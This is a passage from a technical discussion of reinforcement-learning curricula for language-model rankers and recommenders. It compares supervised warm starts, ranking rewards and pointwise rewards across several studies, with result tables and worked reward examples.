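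The table compares results with and without a warm start. The film models write lists of 20 recommendations, and their results are NDCG for the top 20. The other results are on a scale of 0 to 100. The document scorer is Cai and colleagues' model, and the passage ranker is described below.

| Task and model size | Supervised only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film lists, 0.5 billion | 0.0704 | 0.0431 | 0.1079 |
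| Film lists, 1 billion | 0.0819 | 0.0884 | 0.1153 |
| Film lists, 3 billion | 0.0842 | 0.1039 | 0.1283 |
| Document scores, 4 billion | 32.8 | 31.8 | 33.8 |
| Passage lists, 7 billion | 33.15 | 28.69 | 35.74 |

Zhu and colleagues trained the film models with Rank-GRPO. Without the warm start, the smallest model reached only 40% of its best score, compared with 77% and 81% for the larger two. Before any training, the three models' lists contained 0.2%, 2.6% and 9.6% of the reference films. If a model almost never recommends a relevant film, nearly all the lists in a group get no reward, and even separate credit for each position can't help.

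After supervised training, more than 99% of the recommended films were in the catalogue. This warm start gave the models a better starting point, and its examples, which were based on GPT-4o's lists, also taught them something about which films to suggest. A pointwise first stage that uses the same labels as the ranking stage can't add extra information like this.

The passage ranker in *ReasonRank* (2025) reads 20 passages at a time, reasons about them and writes out a ranking. Trained with reinforcement learning alone, it scored 28.69 on the search benchmark BRIGHT, worse than leaving the passages in the search engine's original order (30.59). The supervised examples were complete rankings with reasoning, written by DeepSeek-R1, so this result supports giving the model examples before rewards, but not teaching it to score before it ranks.

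The reasoning also made reinforcement learning more useful. Reinforcement learning added 2.59 points after a warm start with reasoning, compared with 0.64 when the model had learned to output only the ranking. Perhaps reinforcement learning has more to improve when the model writes out its reasoning, since different attempts can then reach different rankings for different reasons.

Long and colleagues combined scoring and ranking within the warm start. One model scored 50 documents separately, and another ranked them together. They then sorted the documents by the geometric mean of their positions in the two lists, so a document in first place on one list and fourth on the other counts as second. Their policy learned to write scores that followed this combined order, then trained on NDCG and other rewards. A developer with good teacher models can thus put comparisons into the training data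 before using a ranking reward.

Zhang and colleagues show that a ranking reward can sometimes work without a warm start. They used ArenaRL's tournaments to train Qwen3-8B, which at first scored 0% on travel requests for nearby places and reached a peak of 71% by step 160. A model with a warm start scored 66.1% on the same requests after ArenaRL training. But Qwen3-8B's developer had already trained it to follow instructions, while the warm-started model began as the raw Qwen3-8B-Base. The 71% is also the highest score in a single run, on one of five kinds of request.

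Tournaments rank responses to the same prompt, so a judge can often pick the least bad one even if all of them are poor, and wrong scores for unrelated inputs can't distort the result. Starting with scores makes the most sense when the program instead ranks separate inputs by the policy's own scores.

### Other staged methods

Several other methods move from easy tasks to harder ones, though not always from scores to rankings. *ProRank* (2025) starts with small language models that have trouble giving a valid yes-or-no answer about a document's relevance. A first stage of reinforcement learning rewards the right format and answer, and a second stage teaches finer scores. *Curr-RLCER* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a recommendation model to predict whether a user will like an item, then to predict the user's rating, and then to write an explanation. The task changes along with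 the reward, so any benefit could come from either.

*Re³Rank* (2026) gives a less encouraging example of training in stages. Its generator writes reasoning about a search, and its scorer uses that reasoning to rank documents. In one experiment, the researchers trained the scorer on reasoning from the untrained generator, froze the scorer, and then trained the generator with the NDCG of the scorer's rankings as the reward. They conclude that training the generator and scorer in turn limits how well the two work together, and prefer to train both at once. A frozen scorer can't adapt as the generator's reasoning changes. Song and colleagues' curriculum avoids this problem because it compares the policy with human scores in both stages.

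Finishing with a ranking reward isn't always better, either. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to summarise LinkedIn members' profiles and job searches. For the pointwise reward, a second model read the summary and predicted whether the member had applied for one particular job. For the listwise reward, the second model ranked five jobs, and the summary earned the ranking's NDCG. The two rewards were used as alternatives rather than one after the other.

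They then gave the summaries to LinkedIn's system for predicting clicks. Its accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.743 with hand-made features, 0.749 with summaries from the listwise reward and 0.769 with summaries from the pointwise one. Arora and colleagues suggest that the pointwise reward did better because the click predictor, like that reward, learned from one job at a time. Length may matter too, since the pointwise summaries were longer and more detailed. When they were cut to their first two lines, the predictor scored 0.747, about the same as with the listwise summaries.

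### When to switch

Song and colleagues give no rule for when to begin stage two, so a developer has to rely on indirect signs. The first requirement is that nearly every response has a valid format, because a response without a readable score can't be ranked, and Song and colleagues' method removes the format reward when stage two begins.

The policy's average score should also be about right. If its scores are far too low overall, a ranking reward can penalise a correct response, as in the example of the biased policy. Comparing the distribution of predicted scores with that of the human scores would reveal this. The developer can also check the ranking reward on stored responses before training on it. Of two responses to the same input, the one whose score is closer to the human score should usually get the higher reward. If that response often doesn't, it is too early to switch.

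Zero-variance groups are another sign, because the current reward no longer separates their responses. The *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) gives this as one reason for replacing its old reward, the share of a user's known items that the system retrieved. Every response in a group could earn the same reward. The new reward averages the live ranking model's scores for the top items, and these scores vary more finely.

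But the developer should check why the rewards are equal. Suppose an input deserves a 4, and the policy answers 3 four times and 5 four times. All eight responses get a pointwise accuracy reward of 0.75, but a ranking reward can be lower for whichever error disrupts the order more. If the policy instead answers 3 all eight times, switching to a ranking reward would only add noise from the other scores in each slice.

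A plateau on validation data is a less reliable sign. In Zhu and colleagues' supervised stage, the validation loss stopped improving after about 800 steps, but they started reinforcement learning from the step-1,500 checkpoint because it had memorized the film catalogue better.

The most direct test is to save the model at a possible switching point and continue training it twice for the same number of steps, once with the old reward and once with the new. This requires one extra run and would also control for training time, which Song and colleagues' experiments did not. A third run, starting from the original model with the ranking reward, would show whether the first stage helped.

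### Why the pointwise reward should stay

A ranking reward doesn't determine the scale of the scores, so it makes sense to keep a pointwise reward in stage two if anyone will use the scores themselves. How well this works depends on the pointwise reward's weight and on the starting policy.

Suppose the policy has drifted and scores every input one point too high. An input that deserves a 3 gets a 4, and its twin, which deserves a 1, gets a 2. One response then gives the first input the correct 3. It gains 0.25 from the pointwise reward but loses 0.19, after weighting, because the gap between the twins is now too small. If the input also drops four places in the slice, the response loses another 0.17. Its total reward is then 0.11 lower than that of the inflated responses, so training discourages it.

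With weights of 1, 1.5 and 1, the pointwise reward may be too weak to correct a scale that has already drifted, but it is better at preventing drift. If the scale is right at the start of stage two, a response that is one point too high does worse on all three rewards. This may be the best argument for putting scores first, since the later rewards tend to preserve the scale set in the first stage.

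Raising the weight of the pointwise reward would help. With weights of 1.5, 1 and 1, the correct response in this example gains 0.38 and loses 0.30, so training favours it. Song and colleagues got a Spearman correlation of 47.30 with those weights, 0.88 points below their best result. Some of that difference may be chance, and a developer who needs accurate scores might accept the lower correlation anyway.

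Some researchers constrain the ranking reward in other ways. Long and colleagues' small reward for matching a target distribution is meant to stop the policy from writing extreme scores that improve the ranking without reflecting relevance. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* sets minimum levels for alignment, diversity and length, and the main reward counts only if the output meets all of them. A minimum level prevents a high ranking reward from compensating for a failure on another measure, but it gives the policy no reason to improve on that measure after reaching the minimum. A reward that keeps rising as the error shrinks is better for scores that need to be accurate.
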